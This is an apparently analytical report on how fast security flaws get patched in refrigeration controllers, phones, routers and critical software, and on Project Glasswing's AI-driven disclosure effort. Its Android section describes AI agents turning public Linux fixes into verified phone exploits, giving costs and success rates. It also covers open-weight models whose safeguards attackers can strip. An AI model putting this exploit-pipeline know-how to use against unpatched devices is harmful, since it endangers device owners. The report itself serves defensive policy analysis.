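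The comparison with 14 months of patching is still a little unfair, because most of those months came before the attack, when owners had little reason to hurry. But there is no sign that they were disconnecting controllers then either. In August, Claroty advised owners not to expose the panels and quoted a Censys count of 2,765 worldwide. On 11 October the count was 2,991, though the two searches may have differed slightly.

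Owners outside France had a warning and mostly didn't act on it. The number of exposed panels in other countries fell from 1,166 to 966 over the same three days, or 17%. (Poireault's article attaches the dates the other way round, but the worldwide total for 11 October fits only this order.)

Three weeks later, on the night of 1 November, attackers struck again in about a dozen European countries. *Danfoss bekræfter* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that the victims included older Danfoss systems of the kind hit in France. The second wave reached at least 17 businesses in the Netherlands and others in Sweden, Ireland, Belgium and Luxembourg, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Danfoss er igen involveret i cyberangreb* (2026). In October the Netherlands had only 62 exposed panels on old versions, so the attackers may have reached a large share of them. The same night, someone reset cold rooms at three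 French blood service sites to 110°C, and staff had to intervene.

France is not on Jyllands-Posten's list of countries where the second wave hit shops. This may mean disconnecting worked, but the list dates from the day of the attack and is probably incomplete. By 5 November the number of exposed controllers was falling again, as Lake reported in *European Refrigeration Controller Exposure* (2026).

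The exact number of exposed controllers is uncertain. Over most of a week, Doriane's firm, Onyphe, found 6,212 internet addresses with a Danfoss panel, twice as many as Censys, but one address does not always correspond to one controller. Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* warns that such counts are too high, partly because they include decoys. The 71% drop is more reliable than the totals because Censys counted the same way each day. If some of the panels were decoys, which researchers had no reason to switch off, the real drop was slightly larger.

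Even owners running version 5.3.2, the newest at the time of the first attack, would have had more patching to do after October. In November Germany's cybersecurity agency warned of flaws in every version up to and including 5.3.2, according to EconoTimes' *Germany Warns Operators to Secure Vulnerable Danfoss Refrigeration Controls* (2026). On 2 December *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix* (gHale, 2026) reported another flaw, for which Danfoss was still preparing a patch. Owners who had taken their controllers off the internet in October were already safe from direct attacks through these flaws, although an intruder inside the store's own network could still use them.

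## Patching times in phones, routers and other embedded devices

Phones, routers and cameras run built-in software, or firmware, that combines parts from several organisations. A fix may have to pass through all of them before the owner can install it, which makes these devices harder to fix than a refrigeration controller, whose maker can usually write the patch itself.

### The chain a fix travels

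Android phones run a version of the Linux kernel. When Linux developers fix a flaw, other maintainers copy the fix into the older Linux versions that phones use. Google merges those versions into kernels that all Android makers share. The phone maker then builds a shared kernel into a firmware update, tests it and sends it to owners, who install it.

Flaws in a phone's chips originate with the chip maker rather than the phone maker. In *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou*, Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy (2024) matched 3,676 chip flaws with 6,866 phone models. Four companies make 99% of smartphone chipsets, so one flaw often affects hundreds or thousands of models, and each model needs its own update. Chip makers seldom kept to the usual 90-day timeline, and phone makers' updates were often late or hard to trace. Owners can't easily check whether their phones have the fixes, because the security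 update date on an Android phone refers to Android's own bulletins, which may leave out chip flaws.

A device can be unpatched because the fix is still on its way, because the owner hasn't installed it, or because no fix will ever come. A scan from outside often doesn't show which reason applies, but a head start helps with each in a different way.

### Phones: the fix arrives late

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how quickly Android vulnerabilities can be exploited and how quickly they are patched. They started with every Linux CVE from January 2024 to September 2026 and had AI agents try to turn the public fixes into attacks on phones.

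| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Linux CVEs with a public fix | 10,301 |
| In code that an ordinary Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Likely to corrupt memory or leak data | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a suitable Android version | 152 |
| Triggered by an agent from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a verified exploit | 17 |

The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. They had the fix and the kernel's source code but no example of how to trigger the flaw, and they couldn't search the web. Each attempt had a budget of $1,250. To verify an exploit, a separate program installed it as an app on a fresh virtual phone with the normal protections on. The app had to take full control of the phone and read a secret file.

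A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 agent-hours and $321. Including screening and failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per exploit. The exploits worked in a median of 9 out of 10 repeat trials, and the agents adapted them to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones in 12 of 14 trials. A larger budget would probably have produced more exploits, since 16 of the 21 failed attempts reached their spending limit.

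These exploits all start from an app already on the phone, so an attacker would first have to break into an installed app or persuade the owner to install a malicious one. People had published exploits for 10 of the 38 flaws before the experiment, and the agents succeeded on seven of those 10. The agents couldn't look these exploits up, but some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data.

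Shehada and Qian then measured how long the fixes for the 17 exploited flaws took to move down the chain. They counted each flaw once for every kernel branch (a separately maintained version of the code) or phone model it affected.

| Destination of the fix | Cases | Median time since the Linux fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Android branches, patched cases only | 201 | 21.5 days |
| Shared Android branches, with unpatched cases | 397 | At least 71.4 days |
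| Pixel phones, patched cases only | 8 | 181 days |
| Pixel phones, cases still unpatched | 9 | At least 154 days |

The 181-day median rests on only eight cases, six on the Pixel 9 and two on the Pixel 10, so one or two more could change it by weeks. The rough length of the delay is more certain, since all eight fixes took over 60 days, seven took over 90 and four took over 180. Counting from the CVE's publication instead of the Linux fix lowers the median only to 149.5 days.

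Pixels are also among the better-maintained Android phones. Google makes the Pixel and maintains the shared kernels, so it doesn't have to wait for another company to pass on the fix. Other makers' phones may well take longer to patch, but Shehada and Qian didn't measure them.

Most of the delay came after the fix had reached a shared kernel. Google regularly adds Linux fixes to its main Android branches, but a phone runs a dated copy of one branch, and that copy receives only selected fixes. For one flaw, a copy with the fix was available on 1 July 2026. The Pixel 10 stayed on an older copy until at least 15 September, through three firmware releases, two of which updated the kernel. An owner who installed every update on release day would still have had the flaw. Four of the eight fixes reached the phones only when Google switched them to a newer copy.

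One possible reason is that nobody had marked the fixes as urgent. Only 3 of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins. Fixes for well-publicised flaws reached Pixels a median of 96 days after they were available in a suitable shared kernel, compared with 161 days for the others, but these medians come from only three and five cases respectively. Even the publicised fixes were slow. A public account of how to exploit GhostLock, one of the best-known flaws, on Android came out 62 days before the first fixed Pixel firmware.

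### Routers and cameras: makers miss affected models

Router and camera makers often reuse code, so a flaw in one model is likely to be in others. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) measured how many affected models the makers overlook. Using software that imitates the devices, they ran 54 published exploits against 3,569 firmware versions from 566 models by eight makers.

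At least one exploit worked on 312 of the models. In 181 models, the newest firmware still had a flaw that no public source had linked to that model, so updating would not have protected their owners. An internet scan suggested that about 1.04 million of these devices were online, give or take about 200,000.

A Netgear flaw from 2017 shows how vulnerable models can go unpatched. The researcher who found it reported four models. Netgear confirmed one, dismissed the other three and found six more that had the flaw. It patched only the model it had confirmed from the report, because the six were past the end of support. Tay and colleagues then found five vulnerable models that nobody had listed, which meant that only one of the 15 models tested or reported as vulnerable got a patch.

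Rivera Pérez, Hernandez Ganan and van Eeten's *Dataset to Examine the Vulnerability Counts and Patching Behavior* (2023) gives a more favourable picture of makers. It covers 2,741 flaws from 104 makers, and those that specialise in connected devices released more patches on time than the others did. This is compatible with the findings of Tay and colleagues, because a maker can promptly patch the flaws it acknowledges and still leave many devices exposed. The dataset starts from flaws in the official US database, while many of the models that Tay and colleagues broke into were missing from any such record.

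Average patching times in days are rare for these products, and the few that exist need careful interpretation. *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (2022) gives an average of about 953 days for the camera maker Axis to patch a published flaw, with a maximum of 6,017 days, or more than 16 years. Some of the longest cases may be old flaws in third-party components, in which case the count could have begun before the camera model existed.

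Reused software libraries are a common source of old flaws in device firmware. *AutoFirm* (2024) reports that 80% of the library flaws it identified had been discovered at least four years before the firmware was released. It matched flaws by library version, so attackers may not be able to reach all of them.

Some makers are hard even to notify. Rowe reports in *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure* that only 35.59% of makers of connected consumer products had a policy for receiving reports of flaws. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026) found that every sampled product from several UK retailers was compliant, but that smaller makers still lagged far behind. It credits the retailers' results to British regulation.

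### Fixes that wait for the owner

Once the firmware is out, the owner has to install it. Tay and colleagues counted devices by model, so their figures don't show how many owners had installed the available fixes. After 14 months, 74% of the French refrigeration controllers were unpatched, which suggests how slow neglectful owners can be.

Hospitals have reasons to be careful when patching medical devices, since a faulty update could harm a patient. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) cites NHS Digital guidance that patching these devices can take three months after the patch becomes available. This is a planning figure, and actual times may be longer.

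An owner who fully controls the equipment can update it much faster. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a data-centre operator that designs its own network cards. New firmware used to go out only with scheduled maintenance, so it took over 60 days to reach 90% of the cards and over 120 days to reach the last ones. A tool that targets the machines needing an update cut the rollout to under four weeks.

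The operator also saved time by writing its own firmware. It had a tested fix for one serious memory fault in about five weeks, while faults in other companies' cards usually took around five months to resolve. These were reliability faults, but security fixes go through much the same testing. Few hospitals or households could do the same, but a maker that sends out automatic updates can do some of this work for them.

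### Devices that will never get a fix

Routers often stay in use for six to ten years, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*, and nothing on the device warns its owner when support ends. In the scan by Tay and colleagues, makers no longer supported about 1.88 million of the vulnerable devices and still supported 60,800. This ratio of about 30 to 1 doesn't show what share of all routers are out of support, because the exploits went back to 2010 and so were more likely to work on old models.

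Being within the support period didn't guarantee a fix either. Tay and colleagues found 467 working combinations of a model and an exploit. In 139 of these, the exploit became public while the maker still supported the model, and 109 of the 139 remain undisclosed and unpatched. (The paper's text calls the 139 "device models", but its table shows that they are combinations.)

Attackers often exploit unsupported equipment. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) examined 181 flaws in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which connect a network to the internet. The firm had added all 181 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. It classed 42.5% as affecting products that were at, or probably at, the end of their life. The products in the "probably" group had received no update for at least two years, so a few of their makers might still issue a patch.

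The share was higher for flaws used by botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. VulnCheck puts it at 65%, but the counts in its chart, 21 out of 35, come to 60%. By contrast, all seven flaws linked to ransomware were in business equipment.

Only 43 of the 181 flaws were on CISA's KEV list. One likely reason is that CISA generally lists a flaw only if there is a fix or another clear remedy. Patching times based on that list therefore leave out many devices that nobody can patch.

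CVE dates can be just as misleading. Exploit code for one D-Link home router had been public since July 2015, but the flaw had no CVE number until VulnCheck assigned one in mid-2025. If time-to-exploit were counted from the CVE date, attackers would seem to have needed no time.

### Directive 26-02: replacement as the remedy

In February 2026, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02 ordered US civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices. A fact sheet that CISA issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), defines a device as unsupported when its maker no longer monitors it for defects or issues security updates. The fact sheet lists firewalls, routers, load balancers and remote-access gateways among the devices at risk. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the directive also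 covers equipment that contractors manage for an agency.

Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the timetable, to which the dates below add the months from 5 February:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update devices that can run a supported version, unless this would disrupt essential work |
| 3 months (May 2026) | List the devices that CISA identifies as unsupported |
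| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove and replace devices whose support had already ended |
| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove the remaining unsupported devices they have identified |

The removal deadlines have not passed yet, so nobody can say how well the order has worked. A year is a long time to leave a vulnerable firewall in place, but an agency has to find the money, buy the new device and move its settings across without cutting off its staff. Replacement has an advantage over a patch because the new device will also get fixes for flaws found later.

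CISA can act faster in an emergency. In 2025, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA told agencies to disconnect unsupported devices and upgrade the rest.

Neither order applies to households or private companies. The fact sheet urges other organisations to follow the same advice, but owners of old home routers are unlikely to read it.

### What a few months can change

Defenders could use a head start to get fixes from the shared kernel to phones faster. At the pace of the eight Pixel cases, a fix published on the first day of a six-month head start would have about an even chance of reaching the phone before the head start ended. In the meantime, attackers could use models they already have to develop an exploit from the published fix.

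Google could patch its phones faster without an exclusive model. Shehada and Qian spent about $2,300 to narrow 10,301 CVEs to the 38 that an app could trigger. Google could run a similar search every month and put the fixes for those flaws on its phones first, without building any exploits. It would still have to test the updates, but in at least half of the eight cases the fix was already in another copy of the same kernel.

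Finding more flaws does little for owners who haven't installed the fixes they already have. The months of a head start are better spent turning on automatic updates and agreeing in advance how to test and install urgent ones. Even then, medical devices would have little time to spare. The hospital in the earlier example installed its patch in 60 days and was safe on day 135. If it had taken the three months in the NHS guidance, it would not have been safe until about day 165.

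A better tool for finding flaws can do harm when devices are no longer supported. If defenders publish a flaw that the maker won't fix, attackers can use it and owners have no patch to install. A few months is enough to find such devices and disconnect them or restrict access to them, as French supermarkets did in days. But a router can't do its job offline, so most router owners would have to buy a new one.

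Makers could also use the time to patch more of their old models. Tay and colleagues compared the web-server programs of two Asus routers, one no longer supported and one still receiving updates. The programs had the same flaw, and 60% of their functions shared over 95% of their code. A fix for one would probably have worked on the other with little extra effort. AI could make such fixes cheaper to find and adapt, but normally only the maker can issue an official update, and it earns no further money from a router it sold eight years ago.

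## Project Glasswing: what defenders fixed during a period of exclusive access

Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of defenders getting a strong AI model before attackers. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, after its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

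### How long access stayed exclusive

Others gained access in steps over the next six months.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview | 0 |
| About 14 April | Thousands of verified defenders, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | 7 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, to Mythos Preview, once they met security requirements | 56 |
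| 9 June | The public, to Claude Fable 5, with risky cyber work blocked | 63 |
| 21 August | Business customers, to code scans by Mythos 5 but not to the model itself | 136 |
| 6 October | Security professionals whom Anthropic approves, to its strongest models | 182 |

SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which soon gave defenders outside Anthropic's partner group a specialised model too. GPT-5.4-Cyber was probably weaker than Mythos Preview. In May the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

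Fable 5 seems to have been the first comparable model that any developer made generally available. Its release date of 9 June comes from mythos.one, an unofficial and somewhat unreliable source that lists the 7 April launch as unconfirmed even though Anthropic's announcement carries that date. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) confirms the release but gives no date. Fable 5 blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which can serve attack as well as defence, and passed high-risk requests to the older Opus 4.8. Attackers who couldn't get around these safeguards gained little from the model.

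If Fable 5 ended exclusive access, that access lasted nine weeks after the announcement, plus the several weeks when many partners had already been using Mythos Preview. The model's full hacking ability has never been on general sale. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened applications for access to it to security professionals on 6 October, almost exactly six months after the announcement.

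Nobody knows when attackers first had a model as good as the one defenders were using. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months of 2 June. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the best models by about eight months. Counting from 7 April, an equivalent open-weight model would arrive in early December 2026. In August, the PaperCut attacker already had a model good enough for the narrower task of turning a published fix into an attack.

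### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

While the partners checked their own products, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its 22 May update, six weeks after the launch, gives a count for each stage.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
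| High or critical and reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of the missing flaws were still waiting to be checked. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had to reproduce each candidate and reassess its severity, and by May they had checked 28% of the 6,202. They rejected 165, or 9% of those they checked, and downgraded another 493. Anthropic calculated that, at the same rates, all 6,202 would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones.

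After a flaw was confirmed, someone had to check that no fix existed and write a detailed report. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for this step. The 530 reported flaws include 175 that only the model had rated and that maintainers had agreed to receive unchecked, so the 530 are not all among the 1,094.

The last and steepest drop, from 530 to 75, happened on the maintainers' side. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and low-quality AI-generated reports were already taking up their time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches.

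Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Like some of the averages for company networks, this one presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. If Anthropic had sent its reports at a steady rate from 7 April and each flaw had taken exactly two weeks to patch, about 69% of the 530 reported flaws would have had a patch by 22 May, compared with the actual 14%.

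Maintainers dealt with serious flaws first. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) relayed totals for all severities to a security mailing list, showing that 97 of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects had been patched. Excluding the serious flaws leaves 1,066, of which 22 (2%) had been patched.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched, thought there was something "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because early publication would put users at risk. To allow checks later, it publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that matches the report only if the report hasn't changed. The hash can show that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash,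 but not that the flaw is real, so it meets only part of Schneier's objection.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well within the usual 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and the reports were adding to an "already-overloaded" system. It expected many more patches soon.

By 20 August, all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were at least 90 days old. In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all 421 were for those early reports, only 26% of the reports would have led to a patch. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, since 1,129 of the 1,596 were sent unchecked, and some will have been fixed quietly. But the 90-day period clearly wasn't the main reason there were so few patches.

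### Owners who fix their own code

Organisations working on their own software moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By late November Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These issues may include much smaller weaknesses than the flaws Anthropic reports to others.

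Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. The May update doesn't say how many of those bugs the company had fixed. The launch partners as a group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, but nobody has published a total for how many they fixed. There are only hints, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches.

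Anthropic attributes the difference in speed mainly to who does the work. A company that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't have to write a report for a stranger, wait for a reply or agree on a publication date. Its engineers are paid to fix the flaw, know how the program is used, and can decide when to release the fix. Open-source software can be patched quickly too. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla has staff who can drop other work when 271 flaws arrive at once.

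Many partners also had the model write the patches. This saves less time in outside projects, where a maintainer still has to understand, test and take responsibility for each change.

The comparison is rough, because each owner decides what to count as a flaw and no outside firm checks the total. It is also weak evidence about the value of exclusive access. The 2,100 patches made through Claude Security came from Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so those companies could have done the same work without Project Glasswing.

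### The count in September and November

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of every open-source finding it has reported or plans to report. The ledger went unchanged for about three months after May. In July, Garrity (2026) complained in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline without any new details. Anthropic then updated the ledger in bulk, and Garrity compared it with the dashboard in September and November.

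| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls 217 fixes a "staggering failure" and points out that the ledger gained only 15 in two months. The dashboard shows 208 new patches over the same two months. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also reports 217 fixes.

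The ledger's count of 202 fixed flaws is almost certainly too low. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE together with a fix. A delay in the ledger may explain some of the gap. Anthropic reveals which project a flaw is in only after the disclosure period ends, and Garrity could name the projects behind the 202 fixed entries, which suggests that a patched flaw stays marked as "disclosed" until about 45 days after the patch.

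The delay can't explain the whole gap, though. All of the 421 patches counted in early September were more than 45 days old by the end of October, yet the ledger still listed only 217. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's questions when the article came out.

Even by the higher count, few flaws were patched. On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed patches for 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers. The number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled since May, to 4,458. VulnCheck divides the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. That combines two separate problems, reporting flaws and patching them, because maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't been told about.

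Checking candidate flaws is the other problem. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a review. The difference of about 4,100 includes flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic says many of the rest are real flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Seven months into the project, maintainers therefore hadn't been told about many confirmed flaws.

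Both counts leave out the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found in their own products. They also include open-source flaws found by other Claude models, some as early as November 2025, so they don't measure only what Mythos Preview achieved.

### Duplicates, severity and the 94% figure

Anthropic's "true positive rate", the share of reviewed candidates that outside firms confirmed as real, rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. VulnCheck doubts this rate because the ledger lists 1,654 entries as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, far more than it lists as fixed. Garrity sees the duplicates as confirming an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them.

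Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that is the same bug as another of its own findings. It uses "withdrawn" for bugs that an outsider had already reported, and also for retractions and some edited entries. A duplicate can still be a real bug, so a high true positive rate is compatible with a large number of duplicates.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives evidence for the original warning. Eighteen of the published findings had already been patched when Anthropic reported them, so reporting those flaws achieved nothing.

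The duplicates still took up maintainers' time. By early October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard shows only 3,225, because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. So roughly a third of the unchecked reports seem to have been repeats or mistakes.

The dispute over severity is more serious. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic responds that maintainers often have project-specific rules, which the model doesn't have access to when it rates severity.

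Anthropic's own comparison looks far better. In November, the outside firms and Claude agreed on the grade of 88% of 1,868 findings, and the firms rated 96% of Claude's high or critical findings as high or critical too. In May, that figure had been only 69% of the findings that proved real. Much of the improvement probably comes from selection, because the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so many that the firms had downgraded would still be missing from the ledger.

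VulnCheck also argues that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, since attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs. One of the two, in the publishing software Ghost, lets an attacker read a site's database without logging in. But the number would also be low if the project had succeeded and users had patched in time. Most of these CVEs are also only months old, and attackers often first exploit a flaw much later.

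### What the reports cost maintainers

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, gets around the shortage of reviewers by sending results straight to the maintainers of projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says it is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves the checking to maintainers, whom Project Glasswing had promised to help.

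The first detailed results come from curl, a program for transferring data that a vast number of other products use. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. (VulnCheck's November article relied on an unfinished count, in which curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published so far.)

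These results help explain how Anthropic can claim a rate above 90% while maintainers complain. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a genuine problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which curl recently raised to keep its workload down. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but says they are "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. The problems are also more theoretical than the ones users report, which come from something going wrong in practice.

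An average can also obscure rare but important findings. Separately from the 45, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult, but curl rated the flaw high severity and fixed it in version 8.23.0.

Some of the patches proposed in good reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. Stenberg doesn't regret signing up, reasoning that someone else with a capable model would probably have reported the same problems. But he suggests that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

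The flood of AI-assisted reports, from Anthropic and many others, has also changed how curl discloses vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, it has discussed those of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help with them. Over 90% of the reports it had received in the past few years fell below high severity. Stenberg admits that public discussion gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but he sees no way to avoid this because the key maintainers are overloaded. Even when defenders find such a flaw first, the maintainers no longer have a period of secrecy in which to write a patch.

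### Patches written and patches installed

The dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic notes there that users may not have widely installed them. None of the project's published figures measures installation.

For some software this makes little difference. When Cloudflare fixes its own network, its customers have nothing to install. Much of the code that companies patched with Claude Security probably also runs on their own servers, and Firefox normally updates itself.

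wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, is a much harder case. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that it checks, which would let an attacker run a fake banking site that looked genuine to the device. The maintainers have fixed the library, but the fix still has to reach each device through its maker's firmware, and some older devices will probably never get it. The dashboard also lists two flaws in the Linux kernel, and Linux fixes can take about six months to reach even Google's own phones.

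Researchers could measure patch installation for at least some of these programs. The web server nginx and the mail server Exim appear on the dashboard, and an internet scan can often detect which version a server is running. Censys used this method to count unpatched refrigeration controllers in France.

Ee and Kraprayoon warned in June that the head start would be wasted unless someone also helped downstream organisations such as hospitals, water companies and ports. These organisations have few security specialists and can't use a new tool until someone has adapted it to their systems and tested it, whereas Glasswing's first partners were mostly large software and technology companies with strong security teams. Ee and Kraprayoon proposed a government-backed programme that would pick the most exposed organisations and send engineers to work inside them.

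In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to include organisations from power, water and healthcare. In October, six months into the project, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and started a programme to put its own engineers on site with the defenders of critical infrastructure.

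## How much could be patched in three to seven months: a worked estimate

Figures on how many machines received Project Glasswing's patches are missing, but the number can be roughly estimated from the length of the window, the day the fix comes out, and how quickly owners install it. The length of the window is the hardest of these to estimate because it depends on what other developers do.

### How long a window lasts

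Researchers usually estimate the window from open-weight models, since attackers can download them and remove the safeguards. They test an open model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and measure the time between the two releases.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The low estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), did about as well as the best closed models from February. The high estimate comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as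 far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI is less confident in the second result because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also rates GLM-5.2's hacking ability as on par with that of Opus 4.6, a model from February.

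In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months, using an index that combines several hacking tests (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model by then, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That falls between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

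Part of the difference from AISI's estimate comes from the choice of end date. Lee and Barry count back from October, but anyone could download GLM-5.3 from about the end of August. Counting back from then gives roughly five months, well inside AISI's range.

The same choice changes the estimates for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December but 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The release date is the right one for an exclusive-access window, because a capability stops being exclusive once attackers can download it.

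A model's general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability, though. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's measure. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a hacking study where top US models averaged 76.2%. Three months is therefore best treated as the short end of the range, which applies if a developer makes a strong general model and also trains it to hack.

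The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, presumably because developers can tune a model to a test they can see. GLM-5.3 even beat Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws. Zhipu had trained it on practice hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and it did worse than Western models on other security tests.

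The window for Mythos Preview itself probably lasted five to seven months. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, stated that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Its example was GLM-5.3, whose weights had been released about 143 days after Project Glasswing began. Epoch's index still puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, but some of the index's scores are based on only a few tests.

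The evidence is stronger for 4 November, day 211, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that model about level with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. Both dates fall before the eight-month mark that Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate implied.

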